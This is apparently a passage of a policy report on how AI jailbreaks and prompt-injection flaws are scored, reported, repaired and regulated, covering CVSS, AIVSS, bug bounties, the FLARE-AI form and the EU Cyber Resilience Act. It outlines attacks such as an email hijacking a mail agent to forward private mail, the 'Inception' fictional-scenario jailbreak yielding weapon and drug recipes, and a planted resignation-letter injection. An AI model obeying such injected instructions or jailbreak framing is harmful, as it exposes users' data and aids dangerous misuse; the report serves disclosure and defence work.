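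OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to include that context in the score. It covers data poisoning, model manipulation and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks, and it focuses first on agents. The project was at version 0.8 in mid-2026, and its founding members included people from NIST, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. In OWASP's 2025 draft, the assessor averaged a CVSS base score with an agentic score out of 10 for traits such as autonomy, tool use and unpredictability, then multiplied the result by a factor for the environment.

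### Rating the mail agents

In the first case, an email from a stranger hijacks the agent and makes it forward all of the victim's private mail. The loss of confidentiality is high, so the impact part of the CVSS score is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The attacker works remotely (0.85), and the attack is simple (0.77) and needs no privileges (0.85) and no action by the victim (0.85). The exploitability part is therefore 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The total is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5, a high rating. If the victim has to click something, the factor for victim action falls to 0.62 and the score to 6.5.

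CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works. An assessor could rate an unreliable hijack as a high-complexity attack, which lowers the attack complexity value from 0.77 to 0.44 and the overall score to 5.9, but this is a crude adjustment.

For AIVSS, suppose the mail agent gets an agentic score of 6 for its powers and the environmental factor is 1. The 2025 formula then gives (7.5 + 6) ÷ 2 = 6.75. Adding the agent's powers has *lowered* the rating, because 6 is less than 7.5. With an agentic score of 9, the rating would be 8.25.

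On Anthropic's scale, the hijack probably rates CJS-0. The attacker has gained access to someone's mail, but capability gain (*G*) measures expertise in attacking computers, and forwarding mail requires no such expertise. With *G* = 0, the assessor never considers that the attack might work on thousands of people.

If users jailbreak their own mail agent to send threats, all three CVSS losses are zero because the account is used only as its owner intends, so the CVSS score is 0. The 2025 AIVSS formula gives (0 + 6) ÷ 2 = 3, although an assessor might well decide there is no vulnerability to score. The CJS level is also 0, because sending a threatening email requires no hacking. Anthropic also puts fraud and scams without malware outside the scope of its cyber classifiers.

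A jailbroken coding agent makes a useful comparison. Suppose that its own user gets it to find flaws that no other tool can find, and that its agentic score is also 6:

| Case | CVSS 3.1 | AIVSS, 2025 formula | CJS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked mail agent leaks the victim's mail | 7.5 | 6.75 | Probably CJS-0 |
| User's own mail agent sends threats | 0 | 3 | CJS-0 |
| User's own coding agent finds flaws that no other tool can | 0 | 3 | Up to CJS-4 |

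CVSS misses the danger of the coding agent because the damage will occur in somebody else's software, while CJS misses the danger of the hijack because the attacker has stolen access rather than gained skill. A company that sells agents would need both scores and should act on the more severe one, since averaging them would hide the danger in both cases.

The AIVSS formula accounts for the agent's powers but gives a 3 to both a nasty email and a potentially disastrous hacking tool. Its agentic score describes the agent, but the two cases differ in what the jailbreak got the agent to do.

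None of the scales handles the threats well. The recipients may be badly frightened, but they have lost no data and the sender has gained no technical ability. A rating for this case would have to measure harm to people directly, as a content policy does. It would also have to consider scale, because an agent that writes and sends 10,000 personal threats in an afternoon does what the user could not easily do by hand.

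### Anthropic's bounties and the HackerOne program

Anthropic was already paying for jailbreaks before the Fable 5 episode, but only for universal ones. In February 2025 it let the public attack a prototype of its classifiers for about a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. Its private program now pays up to $35,000 per universal jailbreak.

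On June 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a program on HackerOne for potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Techniques that only reveal the system prompt are out of scope because Anthropic already publishes its system prompts. The program pays nothing, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They describe it as open and friendly to disclosure, whereas Anthropic runs a locked-down program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

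They attribute the difference more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risks. After the government's intervention, Anthropic badly needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks but had no comparable incentive in biology. The timing supports this explanation, because Anthropic announced the program in the same post as the end of the export controls.

One reason to treat biological risks differently from software flaws is that a software owner can usually patch a flaw once it is revealed, but nobody can patch the human body against a pathogen whose recipe has been published. OpenAI likewise keeps its biorisk campaigns private. The difference justifies keeping the dangerous output secret, but not necessarily the jailbreak's existence or how long the company took to fix it.

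The lack of payment is harder to defend. Someone who finds a CJS-4 jailbreak of Fable 5 could sell it to criminals, while the HackerOne program pays nothing for reporting it. Anthropic could use its own scale to set rewards, paying nothing for CJS-0 findings and much more at each higher level. Amazon's three words would then have earned nothing, if the scorers agreed that other models could do the same work.

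## Proposals to report safeguard bypasses without first classing them

A severity scale helps only after a report reaches someone who can score it. Under most vendors' rules, a person who gets past an agent's refusals must first work out whether the result is a security vulnerability, a safety issue or neither, because the reporting channel depends on the answer and some problems have no channel. Several proposals published since 2024 would let the finder report the bypass without this step and leave someone else to classify it.

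### Judging a model by its stated purpose

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed the earliest of these schemes, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in 2024. They prefer "flaw" to "vulnerability" because many of a model's failures involve neither an attacker nor a coding error. The developer writes an extended model card, which states the model's purpose and limits. A report is in scope if the model's behaviour departs from the card. The scope can widen over time, and an independent panel settles disputes.

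Longpre and colleagues adopted the broader term for FLARE-AI, a reporting system they published in 2026. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The CVE Program's wording is nearly the same but requires the policy to be a *security* policy. Under FLARE-AI's definition, nobody has to settle whether a refusal rule is a security policy.

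Suppose a mail agent's card describes it as refusing to send threats and ignoring orders from strangers. A user who gets the agent to send a threat has found a flaw, and so has a stranger whose email makes it forward private mail. This is close to the inclusive version of the mechanism criterion, because any behavior that contradicts the card counts as a flaw, whatever the consequences.

The scheme is weak because the developer writes the promise. Anthropic rejected the report of the poisoned calendar event as outside its threat model, and advising users in a card not to connect Claude to untrusted calendars would have had the same effect. A developer could even dismiss a reported flaw by narrowing the stated purpose after receiving the report. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the independent panel, which is probably the part vendors would resist most.

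### The UK's programs for safeguard bypasses

In September 2025 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published *From bugs to bypasses*, their advice on how far the methods of software security can be extended to AI. They use "safeguard bypass" for any technique that defeats a model's protections, so the term covers both jailbreaking a chatbot and hijacking an agent.

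Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* names the two arrangements the NCSC and AISI have in mind, a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme and a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme. Only the second pays people who find bypasses. The two bodies started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for ordinary vulnerability disclosure and drew on AISI's experience of judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in attacking AI agents.

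Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists their main principles. A program should have a clear scope so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review the system and deal with the first weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing.

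With the broad term, a finder no longer has to decide whether a bypass is a vulnerability, but under the first principle the developer still has to say which bypasses it wants reported, so some classing remains. A developer could follow the advice and run a program that covers only biological weapons.

The NCSC and AISI also warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that a program does not make a model safer by itself. Developers need mature security management first, or they might mishandle reported bypasses. A company that can't act on reports would accumulate a list of ways to attack its own product. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University whom Rowe quotes, similarly says that disclosure is not enough unless the defences keep up.

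In effect, the two bodies accept reports based on mechanism (a safeguard failed) and leave the people who sort them to judge impact. They do not say how to judge a bypass's severity when nobody knows where the model will be deployed, a gap that matters most for agents.

### FLARE-AI: one form for every flaw

Longpre and colleagues set out to build the intake form itself. They began by comparing 12 reporting systems, which differed widely in what they accepted and how much they required:

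| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 |
| OpenAI's content report | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 |
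| FLARE-AI | All flaws | 6 | 17–30 |

Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Eight coordinated with other organizations after receiving a report, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness. Three systems already accepted reports of hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents of every kind. All three, including the AI Incident Database, record problems with other people's products and cannot fix them.

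Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Nine worked for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and 14 were academics. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients of reports wanted detail. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the finder accessed it (such as through the website or another company's product) and the finder's location, because local laws differ. Most reporting systems collected only the model's name, or left the rest to an open text box.

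FLARE-AI deals with this conflict by starting with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which later questions the finder sees. Answering yes to the third question stops the normal process and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Everyone else must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The finder can then download the report or send it, in a format that the recipients' software can read, to any number of them at the same time from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

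These opening questions do not cover how the failure came about or whether it damaged confidentiality, integrity or availability. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and note only that safety engineers favour "hazard" and security staff "vulnerability". A finder will therefore produce much the same report whether they call a jailbreak a safety problem or a security problem.

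Adoption is at an early stage. The system has a public demonstration and open-source code, and several organizations have promised to connect their own systems to it. CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the tool, released in July 2026, sends reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Security researchers tested early versions by filing real flaws they had already found, which helped the designers remove confusing terms. Nobody has yet measured whether the system brings in more useful reports or speeds up repairs.

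The form will reach some recipients only through official email addresses, so a better-organized report could still get only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper's email to xAI did. But FLARE-AI would have made it easy to send copies to CERT/CC and other developers.

### Why jailbreak reports fail

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that people who find jailbreaks still face problems after they have located the right reporting form. Some of these problems follow from how vendors class jailbreaks. Probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, and safe harbours may not cover jailbreaks, so a finder could face legal risk for reporting a jailbreak that the vendor would be glad to know about.

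Existing programs usually require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Anthropic's private bounty forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks outside the program without the company's consent, even after they are resolved. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. It is unclear whether someone who has reported a universal jailbreak to one company may tell the other that it also works on its models.

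When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternative, the feedback button, they could mark a response as unsafe or as a harmful action, but they could not describe the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. The details the button records help staff study a single bad answer, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak needs to explain a technique.

The two researchers also suspect that some vendors prefer not to acknowledge reports because a record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence in court. Legal scholars have warned of this incentive. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, though the company later retreated from that position. Vendors clearly worry about liability, but an understaffed safety team could also leave reports unacknowledged, and outsiders could hardly tell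 the difference.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. NDAs should keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but allow finders to alert governments and other affected developers, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Each developer should publish the rubric it uses to grade jailbreaks and, ideally, let finders appeal a grade to an independent expert. Programs should run all year, because finders have nowhere to report jailbreaks once a window of a month or two closes. Developers should also routinely share jailbreak data and remedies. The Frontier Model Forum has already brokered an agreement for this among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much the members use it.

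The longer-term proposal is to hand the work to an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated responses to software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would check who submitters are, grade each jailbreak once against a common rubric, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, the finder could publish and collect a developer-funded bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people jailbreak each model and how long its developer takes to respond.

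Anthropic's HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already meets several of these demands. Anyone can submit without an NDA, publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors. The program covers only one model and one kind of harm, but the same terms could probably apply to a jailbreak that makes an agent commit fraud.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mostly favor judging jailbreaks by impact. They would accept a jailbreak report without first asking whether the jailbreak is a vulnerability, then have specialists judge how dangerous the model's output is. That works for a chemical weapon recipe, but a hijacked mail agent might produce nothing that a chemist or a hacker would find alarming. Their rubric could therefore miss the hijacking, much as Anthropic's severity scale does, unless it also covered the agent's actions.

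The clearinghouse proposal conflicts with FLARE-AI on storage. FLARE-AI keeps no copies by default, partly because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. A clearinghouse would have to keep copies to grade jailbreaks, track repairs and host shared data for training classifiers. It would need to be at least as secure as the companies it served.

### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

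*Anthropic* (2026), an item on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, describes a complaint from December 2026. A security researcher says that Anthropic did not answer him about a jailbreak he had reported, which the company had marked "resolved". Working with staff from CERT at Carnegie Mellon, he had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. The jailbreaks got models to produce recipes for Molotov cocktails and methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. The researcher is probably Kuszmar, because the item links to Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), an *IEEE Spectrum* essay about jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the major models.

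He retested one of the two, called Inception, a few days before Anthropic's initial public offering, and says exactly the same prompts still worked. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, date the offering to November 19. In Inception, the user first asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then adapts it into one without safety rules. The CERT Coordination Center had described the method in its April 2025 note on jailbreaks of several services, so it had been public for almost 19 months by then.

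This account gives only one side, and "resolved" could mean several things. Anthropic may have blocked the prompts in one model, then released a later model in which they worked again. Or it may have closed the report because it judged that the answers added little to what anyone can look up. Anthropic could easily give the finder either explanation.

If the account is right, the prompts hadn't changed, so the usual excuse that jailbreaks can be endlessly reworded doesn't apply. Anthropic could have caught the problem by running the old prompts against each new model before release. Måløy could at least get Microsoft to open a second case over the Word attack on Copilot, but someone who finds a jailbreak that a vendor treats as a content problem has much less basis for insisting that the vendor act. The UK bodies' warning about acting on reports applies even to a company with several reporting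 programs.

### Volume, repairs and urgent reports

The most obvious objection to accepting every report is the volume. Research by FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. Google has had to stop taking some reports about its open-source software because of low-quality AI-written submissions. A short form that anyone can fill in would be easy to flood. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argued in its issue for the week of May 3, 2026, that programs should decide how to take in AI findings before the volume of submissions forces them to.

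Sending one report to many recipients could make this worse. If 50 people each report a jailbreak that affects eight services, the eight companies receive up to 400 reports, and each company has to notice that many of its 50 describe the same trick. Today, most of those people would probably give up after filling in one or two forms. The clearinghouse would handle the volume better than the form alone, because one team would merge the duplicates and grade them once for everybody. It would also cost more, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't estimate how many staff it would need.

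Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 partly supports them. It stopped Amazon's technique within weeks, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that blocking harmless requests is unavoidable in such cases, because the prompts worked by asking the model to fix code, and a developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

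If a process keeps findings secret until they are fixed, an unfixable flaw might stay secret forever. The proposed fixed embargo handles this better than a promise to publish after repair. When the embargo ends, finders could disclose that the weakness exists and still withhold the prompts. A customer deciding whether to give an agent access to the company's mail needs to know about an unfixable weakness even more than about one the vendor will fix next week.

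The objection about urgent reports is the hardest to answer with a form. FLARE-AI's opening questions get the same answers for all three mail-agent settings when each is demonstrated on test accounts. Whether the report concerns a jailbroken chatbot, a user's own agent that sends threats, or an agent hijacked by a stranger's email, the answers are no harm yet, useful to someone with bad intent, and no child abuse material. The questions separate an attack from an accident, but they don't rank the stolen mailbox above the forbidden text. Staff can do that from the later fields on impact and harm, if the finder fills them in.

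Under FLARE-AI, staff at each vendor, rather than the finder, choose whether to judge a report by impact or by mechanism, and they can keep using their own rules. They are usually better able to choose because they know what the agent can access and which checks restrict it. They also have a stake in the answer, so it matters that CERT/CC or another vendor can hold a copy of the same report.

A vendor can avoid delaying urgent reports by ranking them by the harm that could follow within days, however they are eventually classed. Longpre and colleagues heard from recipients that it is critical for this ranking to know whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. Of the 12 systems they compared, only Google's and CERT/CC's collected this information.

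## What full vulnerability handling would require of a vendor

A vendor that has ranked its reports by urgency still has most of the work to do. Two international standards describe that work for ordinary software. ISO/IEC 29147 covers a vendor's dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work, from checking a report to releasing a fix and following up. Their 2018 and 2019 editions predate commercial AI agents, and nearly every step is harder when the flaw depends on a model's behavior.

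Suppose a finder reports that a stranger's email can hijack an AI mail agent and make it forward its owner's private mail. A vendor that treated this fully as a vulnerability would have to confirm the attack, find out which versions it affects, rate its severity, fix the product, test the fix, and tell users and the public.

### Receiving and reproducing the report

For a flaw in ordinary software, a version number and a short program are often enough to repeat the attack. Here the vendor needs the email exactly as it arrived, including any invisible characters, along with the owner's request to the agent, a list of the connected accounts, the permission settings and anything the agent had stored in memory. Because the report contains a working attack, it could also hijack an AI agent that the vendor uses to sort incoming reports, so the vendor should keep such files away from any model with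 tools.

Staff then try to reproduce the hijack on test accounts. The same email may work on one run and fail on the next, so they can't conclude much from a single failure. Suppose they want to know whether the attack works about 50% of the time or only about 5%. They run it *n* times and settle on the higher rate if at least *k* runs succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *i* successes is

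*P*(*i*) = C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *n*. The smallest test that keeps both possible errors below 5% has 11 runs and a threshold of three successes. A 50% attack then has a (1 + 11 + 55) ÷ 2¹¹, or 3.3%, chance of falling short of the threshold, and a 5% attack has a 1.5% chance of reaching it. Eleven runs is very little work for an automated test.

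But an attack that succeeds fewer than three times in 11 runs can still be harmful. One that works 20% of the time has about a 62% chance of producing two or fewer successes. Before closing a report as "not reproducible", staff should run the attack many more times. If it works 5% of the time, they need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

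### Affected versions and severity

A vendor of ordinary software can usually check which releases contain the faulty code. An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the system prompt, the filters, the tools and the user's settings, and the vendor can change most of these on its own servers without issuing a new version number. To find out when the hijack began to work, the vendor needs saved copies of old configurations that it can still run. It also has to repeat the test for each combination of model and settings, so a 59-run check becomes 354 runs with three models and two permission settings.

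The severity rating has to account for how often the jailbreak works and what tools the agent can use. Conventional scores handle these factors badly or leave them out. The rating can also go out of date without any change by the vendor. If the owner later connects the agent to an online bank, the same malicious email could do much more damage.

### Repairing the tools or the model

Engineers can repair an agent by limiting what it can do or by trying to change what the model decides to do. They set limits in the tool layer, the ordinary software that gives the model its permissions, asks the user to confirm actions and isolates tasks from one another. Trying to change the model's decisions means retraining it or putting a filter around it.

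OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the second kind in detail. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker writes an injection, tries it against a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack, several times if necessary. In one attack, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter.

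OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring and safeguards around the model. It still expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, and says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. Its advice to users relies partly on the tool layer. It tells them to read the confirmation requests that appear before the agent sends an email or buys something, and to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need.

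These are some of the repairs available for the mail agent:

| Repair | Layer | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The mail system rejects any message from the agent to an address the owner hasn't approved | Tools | The agent could leak mail by another route, such as a web request |
| A separate process with no access to the mailbox or the send function reads strangers' emails | Tools | Its summary could carry the injected instructions to the main agent |
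| The owner must confirm each forwarded message | Tools | The owner may click "yes" without looking |
| A classifier blocks emails that resemble known injections | Model | A reworded email may get through |
| The developer retrains the model to ignore orders in emails | Model | The success rate falls but probably not to zero |

A vendor shouldn't count the confirmation step as a complete fix unless it has measured how often people catch the attack. In Anthropic's experiment, fewer than one in seven paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

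A vendor can honestly close the report as fixed when ordinary code prevents the forwarding whatever the model outputs, and staff have checked the other obvious routes by which the agent could send the same mail out. If the only repair is a filter or a retrained model, "mitigated" would be more accurate. The vendor should then record the measured success rate and the model tested, and keep the case open for the next model. A vendor may also accept the risk, which can be reasonable if it tells customers it has done so instead of marking the report "resolved".

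### Showing that the repair worked

A small number of runs can show that a repair had some effect. Suppose the email succeeded in 10 of 20 runs before the repair and in 1 of 20 afterwards. If the repair had made no difference, the chance that at least 10 of the 11 successes would come before it would be about 0.2%.

Showing that the remaining rate is low takes longer. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of *n* runs with no successes is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *r* or more with 95% confidence, staff need enough clean runs to bring that figure below 0.05:

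| Rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no successes | Victims among 10,000 recipients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |

If the attack succeeds once, ruling out a 5% success rate takes 93 runs instead of 59. The number of runs in the last row is feasible for an automated test of one email, but an even lower success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send millions of emails.

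All of these figures apply to one fixed email. They don't show whether a reworded version would succeed, as happened with the Word attack on Copilot after Microsoft had stopped the original wording. Staff should test many rewordings, preferably written by people who know what the repair was. Even 59 failures with 59 different wordings don't rule out a 5% success rate the way 59 failures with the same email do, because an attacker doesn't pick wordings at random. A tool-layer repair avoids much of this work, since a rule that blocks unapproved addresses can be checked like any other code.

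The vendor also has to test the agent on harmless tasks. An agent that refuses to forward anything would pass every security test, but customers couldn't use it to handle their mail.

Finally, the vendor should store the old attacks and run them against each new model. Testing 100 attacks 59 times each would take 5,900 runs per release.

### Telling users and publishing an advisory

Users of ordinary software mainly need to know which update to install. If a mail agent runs on the vendor's servers, its owner has nothing to install but needs to know whether any mail has already gone to a stranger. This is hard to find out because a forwarded message looks the same in the logs whether the owner or an attacker asked for it. The vendor therefore needs records that connect each action to the text that led to it. Those records would keep more of people's private mail for longer, so the vendor must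 also protect them and delete them on a schedule.

The public advisory should carry a CVE identifier and name the product, the dates on which customers were exposed, the tools the attack needed and the steps users can take. If the fix only lowers the attack's success rate, the advisory should give the measured rate. It can leave out the wording of the attack email.

### When one model serves many products

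Many developers rent their models from another company. In that case, the mail agent's developer can restrict the agent's tools, but only the model's developer can retrain the model. Both need the jailbreak report, and so do other customers whose agents use the same model.

The UK's AISI found a case of this kind in its evaluation of GPT-5.5, published in April 2026. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse*, AISI's testers needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak, which got harmful answers to every malicious hacking request they tried, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. *Policy Pulse* argues that existing disclosure procedures were not designed for a finding that affects everyone who builds on a model.

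Only the model's developer knows all the companies that use it, but a warning to thousands of companies will probably leak. The developer could first tell them the attack's effect, which tools are at risk, and what precautions would help, such as turning on confirmations. It could give the wording of the jailbreak only to the few teams that have to reproduce the attack. The companies could then protect their customers without waiting for a new model.

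Disclosure deadlines are harder to manage when a technique also works on competitors' models. If five vendors are affected and each independently has a 70% chance of fixing its product within the customary 90 days, the chance that all five finish in time is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A finder who waits for all of them will usually miss the deadline, but publishing the wording as soon as the first vendor is ready exposes the other four vendors' customers.

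A single disclosure date for every vendor, like the embargo that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, is probably the best compromise, provided the report withholds the jailbreak's wording if some products are still open to attack. A vendor that learns in week ten that it is affected could reasonably ask for a short extension. Giving each newly affected vendor a fresh 90 days would be a mistake, because developers keep releasing models and this might delay disclosure indefinitely.

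### Legal protection for testers

A finder who runs an injected email 59 times looks much like an attacker. In the United States, a 2022 Justice Department policy tells prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but *Policy Pulse* points out that it doesn't bind courts or private litigants, or override state law. The UK has no statutory defence for such research.

Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability also affects this protection. The US policy covers good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". If a vendor's rules classify jailbreaks as neither, a tester who jailbreaks its agent has a weaker claim to be doing security research. A vendor that wants these reports would need a safe harbour that names jailbreaks and prompt injection.

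Testers also need accounts that automatic systems won't shut down. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI turned off its account-banning system. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that by the end of the work, anyone developing a universal attack would likely set off many warnings and eventually lose their account. That is good for security, but an honest outsider without special access would lose their account too. Registered test accounts would help, but they wouldn't permit a tester to attack other people's mailboxes, since the vendor can't consent for the owners.

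### Duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) legally requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to follow much of this process. The term covers hardware and software products, together with any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work.

The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't mention code or require that a repair exist. The term "cyber threat" comes from a 2019 EU law, where it means anything that could harm computer systems, their users or "other persons". A model's susceptibility to persuasion easily fits this wording, so the Act gives little support to vendors that exclude a hijack because of how it works.

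The category of *actively exploited* vulnerabilities is much narrower. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission.

The handling duties apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to:

- document their products' vulnerabilities and components;
- address vulnerabilities without delay, in relation to the risks;
- test and review security regularly;
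- publish details of repaired vulnerabilities, including their impact and severity;
- run a coordinated disclosure policy and provide a contact address;
- distribute security updates, generally free of charge.

These duties last for a support period of at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, adds that manufacturers must regularly check whether new threats require new tests, rather than only repeating the same tests at intervals. Testing each new model against only the original email would therefore not be enough.

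The Act also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. This could be a serious problem for agents, because their vendors say that prompt injection has no complete solution. The guidance accepts that nobody can eliminate all risk. But according to Orrick, if the available measures can't adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The mail agent's vendor, for example, might have to prevent it from sending mail while it reads messages from strangers.

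The risk assessment also limits what a vendor can leave out of its threat model. The assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable use, and Orrick writes that manufacturers can't base it on their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. Anthropic told LayerX that the calendar attack on Claude's desktop extensions was outside its threat model. That answer would be harder to defend under the Act, because people who install both a calendar reader and a program that runs code will foreseeably use them together.

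### The reporting deadlines

The reporting duties took effect earlier, on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send:

1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it;
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, describing the product, the exploit and any measures taken;
3. a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available.

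The same 24-hour and 72-hour limits apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, and a final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. An incident is severe if it harms or could harm the product's ability to protect sensitive data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code running on a user's system.

Manufacturers report once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to a national response team, which forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) says the team may delay forwarding it in exceptional circumstances. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirmed that the platform was live by September 14.

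The third deadline is an odd fit for a flaw that nobody can fully repair. A filter that blocks one wording is a mitigating measure, so releasing it starts the 14-day period even though another wording may still work. A vendor that releases nothing doesn't have to file the final report, though it must still send the first two reports and inform affected users.

According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the clock starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a "reasonable degree of certainty". At launch, the platform did not record when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so companies have to keep their own evidence. One well-documented theft could be enough to start the clock for the mail agent's vendor, which doesn't need to know the attack's exact success rate.

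The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for failing to meet these duties at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties cover products already on the market and continue after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

By September 2026, the EU had not changed these deadlines. The proposed Digital Omnibus, which was still going through the legislative process, would create a single entry point for reports under several laws. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, lists the Cyber Resilience Act among them. Addleshaw Goddard writes that the proposal would leave the thresholds and deadlines as they are.

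### How far the Act covers online agents

Many agents run on a vendor's servers, and the Act covers those only in part. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the July guidance includes apps that users download and software packaged for local installation, such as browser extensions. The guidance excludes a web application used only through a browser, unless the application supports the functions of a product the Act covers.

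If people use the mail agent through a phone app, the Act covers the app and the vendor's servers that make it work, but it probably doesn't cover the same agent used through a website. An attacker could steal the same mail with the same email in both cases, but the Act would require only the app's manufacturer to send the 24-hour warning. Other rules may still apply to the website. The EU's NIS2 directive covers many cloud services, and its data protection law, the GDPR, generally requires organizations to notify the authorities of a personal data breach within 72 hours.

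There is another gap when the mail agent uses a model that another company runs on its own servers. The Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw in a component to whoever maintains it, which would fit a model that the agent's developer has downloaded and built into the app. But the Act excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so it may impose no duties for a hosted model, even if that model is what followed the instructions in the email.

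Suppose that all three of the running examples are installed apps on sale in the EU:

| Setting | Is there a vulnerability under the Act? | Must the vendor send a 24-hour warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot writes forbidden text | Doubtful, unless the text helps someone attack computer systems | Probably not |
| User gets their own mail agent to send threats | Arguable, because the threats harm "other persons" | Probably not |
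| Stranger's email hijacks the agent, shown by a researcher on test accounts | Yes | No, because there is no malicious actor |
| Stranger's email hijacks the agent in a real attack | Yes | Yes |

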